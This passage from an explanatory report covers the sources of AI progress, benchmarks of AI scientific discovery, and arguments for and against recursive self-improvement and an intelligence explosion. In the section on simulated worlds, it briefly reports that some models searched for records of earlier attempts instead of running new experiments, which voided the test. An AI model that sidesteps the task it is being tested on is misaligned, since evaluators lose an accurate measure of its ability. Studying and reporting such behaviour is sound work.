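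Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (November 2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question what the estimate for methods means. That estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times over the period. By removing important innovations from small models one by one, they could explain a factor of less than 10, and other published results added another factor of less than 10. Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. For example, if a new method needs C units of computation where the old one needs C^1.2, the new method is 10 times as efficient at 100,000 units and 100 times as efficient at 10 billion. By including such effects, the researchers could account for a gain of 6,930 times at the largest scale, but progress for small models was far slower.

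So the gains from hardware and methods are not independent. The transformer helped much more on large computers, as did some of the improvements in chess programs. *The Price of Progress*, a second paper from November 2025 by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of running models to reach a given score on several tests had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better methods.

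### More computing for each answer

A user can also have the model use more computation on a single question, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers or by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include one. If the chance is one in a billion, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail.

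The user also has to recognize the correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested a small Llama 3 model on school math competition problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model got at least one right answer on 83% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts, on 98%. But the usual ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most common one, were right on only 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. Repeated attempts help much more where a program can check the result, as with computer code that has reliable tests or a fully formal proof.

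Longer reasoning can also reinforce a first opinion. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test for this that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It compares the probability a model gives before and after it reasons or reads new evidence. If opinions that start at 70% end at 80% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 20%, then the starting probability predicts the change with a slope of 0.5. For a Bayesian agent the slope would be zero, because its starting probability would already account for any change it could predict.

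Extra attempts at open research problems can be expensive. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 in September 2026 on a fixed budget. It reportedly solved 5 across all attempts, at a cost of over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Solving even two is impressive, but 63 remained unsolved after the extra spending, and nobody knows how many of those it could solve with ten times the budget.

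The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so the lower score did not show the limit of what it had learned. Neither score measures how well it would do where each experiment takes a month.

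### Physics from old books

In the falling-apple claim, an agent has almost no data. The proposed Einstein test would instead give an AI system everything scientists knew before a major discovery and ask it to make the discovery. For special relativity, the system would train only on material from before 1905. Experts would then ask it to explain a problem that puzzled physicists at the time, such as the behaviour of light. If it requested an experiment that was possible then, they would supply the result. To pass, it would have to produce a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

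This test avoids the main defect of the apple story because the system can request the measurement that would distinguish two theories. It is hard, though, to keep later knowledge out of the test. A modern footnote in an old book could reveal the answer, and so could a question that points to the one fact Einstein realized was important.

Two projects have already trained models on old texts. Michael Hla (2026) trained one with about 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then prompted it with the results of experiments that led to modern physics. It sometimes produced statements close to the later theories, for instance that light comes in definite quantities of energy. Hla considered the model too small for real reasoning. The prompts also made the task much easier by selecting the relevant experiments, and Hla used a present-day language model to help train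 and grade the old one, which is another way modern ideas could have reached it.

In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to write computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, from a few examples in the prompt. It wrote some very short ones correctly, mostly by making small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. It has not rediscovered a major theory. It also learned some later history, such as events of the 1930s and 1940s, because the filtering missed some documents that had the wrong date or contained later additions.

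Both models are small by current standards. Chinchilla's training used about 29 times as much computation as Talkie-1930's and over 1,300 times as much as Hla's, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The two smaller models' failure to derive relativity or quantum mechanics doesn't show that a larger one would fail. But a larger model would need more text. The supply of old books and newspapers is limited, and scanning errors make the existing text less useful.

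### Finding rules by experiment

Invented worlds avoid the leakage problem, because no book describes their laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five such worlds, built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Each simulated world resembles a branch of science but has about five rules unlike those on Earth. For up to 24 hours, a program called Albert has a language model propose hypotheses, choose experiments, run them with simulated instruments and revise its theory.

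GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world about cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that scores rose significantly across models released over about six months.

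The scoring was generous. Each model had three attempts at each world and only the best counted, so a model that succeeded one time in three would have a 70% chance of full credit. Models also lost no credit for claiming false rules, although false rules would mislead real scientists. But the results count against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read, because a model that relied on its knowledge of ordinary chemistry would have got these rules wrong.

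In early runs, some models looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. This made the results meaningless as a test of discovery, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run from the others. They do not regard the behavior as cheating, since old records are useful evidence.

A second test asked models to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients using noisy measurements, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Letting the models write their own analysis programs did not automatically help much. With such programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini models also often wrote search programs too large to finish in the time allowed. Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine had the same problem when its most accurate procedure was too slow for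 the deadline. GPT-5.4 usually wrote smaller programs that tested variations on the best mixture so far. In one run, after a large program ran out of time, the model replaced it with one that tested just two mixtures. The model found a much better material this way and stopped after 21 experiments.

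## AI that improves itself, and whether speed and hardware are enough

AI companies already use language models to do part of the research for the next models. If each system helps build a better one, which then helps more, progress could speed up for as long as the gains grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. Good made this argument in 1965, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later expressed it as a formula. Critics and defenders disagree about how fast the difficulty grows and how much of the work must wait for hardware, data and experiments.

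### Effort divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula is:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence takes. People supply the effort at first, but a capable system can supply more and more of it. If recalcitrance stays low while that happens, an intelligence explosion follows.

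Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, but we can illustrate the formula with invented numbers. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and each month puts in effort equal to its intelligence. Its intelligence grows by 10% a month if recalcitrance stays at 10, but by 0.1 a month if recalcitrance is always ten times its intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | After 1 month | After 10 months | After 100 months |
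|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 1.1 | 2.6 | about 13,800 |
| Rises with intelligence | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |

The two systems are level after a month and still close after ten, so a short run of measurements would hardly tell them apart.

Bostrom also describes a steeper case, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. This requires recalcitrance to fall as the system improves, or effort to grow faster than intelligence does.

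### What a Bayesian agent can improve by itself

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) tried to refute Bostrom by working out how hard it is to improve a single ability, prediction (its "recalcitrance"). Hacking depends partly on predicting computer networks, and manipulation on predicting people. He therefore argues that if an agent can't easily get better at prediction, its intelligence won't explode.

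His agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and he lists four things about it that could improve. The mechanic's car from the start of the report gives an example of each:

| What could improve | Example | Where improvement stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Replacing a rough guess of 70% with the exact 82% | An exact Bayesian update |
| Speed | Getting the answer in a second instead of a minute | The top speed of the hardware |
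| Prior | Starting from a better figure than 20% for flat batteries | The agent can't do this by thought alone |
| Data | Taking a voltmeter reading | No fixed limit |

Benthall defines the prior as whatever bias the agent has that did not come from data. If the agent revises its 20% after looking up more garage records, it is using data, but without new evidence it would only be guessing.

An agent can't get the remaining factors, data and hardware, just by rewriting its own software, and how hard they are to get depends on its surroundings. If each new batch of useful data or chips is harder to get than the last, recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and growth may look like the second row of the earlier table. Benthall concludes that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

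*Don't Fear the Reaper* appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2017, and the first objection there was that it showed only that improvement must stop somewhere. According to this objection, a limit far above human level does not prevent an intelligence explosion, and the important question is how much room for improvement there is just above human level. In chess and diagnosis, better methods brought large gains without faster hardware, which supports this objection.

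Another reader objected that reasoning is more than repeated use of Bayes' theorem. If it weren't, people would differ in intelligence only because of the speed of their brains and the data they had seen. Much of the skill lies in estimating how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis when memory and data are limited, which takes simple but accurate models of the world. The same reader thought an agent could learn good priors, and added that Benthall needed to show that recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence in the range that matters, but had offered little support for this.

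Although Benthall subtitled his paper a refutation, he had already conceded that it was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. His distinction between software and data is still useful, but in AI research a computer can produce the data. To learn which network design has the best inductive bias, researchers train several and compare the results, which are data in Benthall's sense. An AI trying to improve its successor would therefore need computing time for experiments more than it would need observations of the outside world.

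### Naam's 70 per cent

Naam's argument from chemistry included a calculation about self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. "That's not escape velocity", he wrote, in a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes.

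The 70% figure depends on how much work the original team could do. Suppose the team has an intelligence of 1 and can build only its equal in the time available, which takes 1 unit of work. The AI, with an intelligence of 2, does 2 units in the same time, enough to build a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of its own. But the team in the example has just built a mind of intelligence 2, which takes 4 units. The AI would therefore do 8 units and build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83, which is 141% of its own. Later systems reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4.

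In a follow-up post, Naam presented a reader's graph that used this second starting point. He drew the lesson that almost any difficulty that grows faster than in proportion to intelligence prevents a runaway. His exponent of 2 is a guess, however, and the level at which growth stops is very sensitive to it:

| Difficulty grows as | An AI of intelligence 2 builds | Growth levels off at |
|---|---|---|
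| intelligence^1 | 4 | never |
| intelligence^1.1 | 3.8 | 2,048 |
| intelligence^1.5 | 3.2 | 8 |
| intelligence^2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| intelligence^3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

An exponent of 1.1 also produces no runaway, but the last system is about two thousand times as capable as the people who started the process.

The calculation also gives every generation the same time and hardware, an assumption Branwen criticizes. With Naam's exponent of 2, giving every generation twice as long raises the final level from 4 to 8. If the hardware doubles with each generation instead, the systems reach 2, 4, 8 and 16 and never level off.

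A less obvious assumption is that each AI designs its successor from scratch. Engineers normally start from the existing system. If a designer only has to do the additional work, the series with exponent 2 runs 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and keeps rising by a little under 2 each time, so growth is steady and neither explodes nor stops.

Nobody knows the right exponent, or whether one exponent would hold over the whole range. Hertling's friendly reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, which combines several probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely.

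### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence. He doubts that it would then keep accelerating until it was as far above people as people are above mice, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Fast growth often flattens out. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted world population growth up to that time and projected an infinite population by 2026.

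One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so they needed far more people and money to do it. He argues that the problem would remain if AI systems did the research, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

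He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating power all take time, and transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, he argues that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, 33 million times as many, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go and other tasks.

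That last comparison is the weakest, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the same progress in chess is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time, and this has grown exponentially or faster in recent years. But Forethought warns that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

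Diminishing returns are a stronger objection, and economists have a model that includes them:

rate of improvement in efficiency ∝ L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the number of researchers. λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time if β is above zero. But if AI systems are the researchers, more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and rises over time if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%, even though ideas are getting harder to find. With β at 1, each doubling lowers it by 13%.

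So the growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't by itself settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. That depends on two numbers that someone has to measure, and they may change as research goes on. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he examines the positive case for an explosion. Bostrom suggests that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. No single person has read it all, so an AI that had might make connections that everyone else has missed. But that would be a single large gain, and an explosion requires repeated gains.

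### A cycle that cannot shrink to nothing

Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the universal prior behind AIXI, also described a simple intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

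Forethought shows that capability reaches infinity in this example almost entirely because the intervals between doublings shrink. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so capability can't reach infinity however large the gains per round are. If no doubling could take less than three months, Solomonoff's computers would be 32 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast, and their speed would then multiply by 16 each year.

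In practice, the minimum time an improvement takes depends on what is being changed. An AI can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The AI will probably run out of quick improvements soon if nothing else changes.

A minimum time rules out only the most extreme version of the argument. Forethought notes that if AI made research just ten times faster, with no further acceleration, people would get a decade of progress every year, which could already be dangerous. Ten is also the maximum speed-up in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, so his objection is compatible with changes that most people would consider very fast.

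### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The company has also said it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. These findings are compatible, because an AI can take over a quarter of the work without making the slowest part faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

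*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other measures. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong, and an influential METR study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI had reduced their productivity. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but additional code does not necessarily mean more progress.

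Tests of the models themselves show mixed results. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models also generally beat people who get 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

None of these figures directly shows whether the feedback can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure of this, similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 their effects die away. An AI company's number could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up. The company could also progress quickly while below 1, for example by buying more chips.

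### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research has reached that threshold. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of hardware stopped growing.

By their figures, research effort has been tripling each year. Algorithmic efficiency has too, so a given level of performance takes a third as much computing as it did a year before. A tripling in efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again without extra people or chips, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

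Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. For each point to raise it by 15%, AI would have to make researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

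They call this a rough calculation, and different inputs can reverse the result. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range widely, and the threshold changes with them:

| Efficiency of algorithms grows each year by | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The highest estimate would put the threshold below 9%. But if algorithms are improving that quickly, research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. The fourfold gain in productivity is also very likely too high. If the true gain is twofold, each point has been worth only about 4%.

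Even a loop that passed the threshold might accelerate only some abilities. AI improves fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster. Some of those tasks leave little room for improvement. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues think that a short burst of progress, mostly in programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than faster progress in all abilities.

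### Computing for experiments

Suppose a research project takes a person 90 days of thinking and 10 days of running experiments. A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast finishes the thinking in 13 minutes and then waits 10 days for the experiments. To finish sooner, it needs more computing power for its experiments, or it has to learn more from each one.

Experiments already use most of the computing in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models. The rest went into experiments and other training runs.

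Economists disagree about how well extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, and that AI then multiplies the amount of thinking while the computing for experiments stays fixed. Three standard formulas give very different results for total research effort:

| Thinking multiplied by | Easy to substitute | Intermediate | Hard to substitute |
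|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | about 250,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 |

In the last column, a million times as much thinking less than doubles the research effort. In the first, scarce experiments slow research down but never stop it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to find out which column is closest to the truth, but their results were inconclusive. One reason is that it isn't clear whether researchers need larger experiments as the models they train get larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

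A clever researcher could run smaller experiments, but the benefits of some discoveries appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem. In the usual model, capability equals the efficiency of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of computing used in training. In the extreme model, raising efficiency stops adding capability once efficiency equals the amount of training computing. With 1,000 units of computing, raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 increases capability a hundredfold in both models. Raising it from 1,000 to a million increases capability another thousandfold in the usual model and adds nothing in the extreme one. In the extreme model, AI researchers could therefore invent brilliant methods that wouldn't increase capability until more computing was available.

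The world's total computing capacity for AI is already growing by about 3.3 times a year. Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This second feedback loop is slower because data centres take time to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

Algorithms may also be suited to large computers because people designed them while computing power was growing quickly. A company that expects ten times as much hardware in two years has little reason to look for methods that get the most out of what it has now. If hardware stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for such methods, but nobody knows how many exist.
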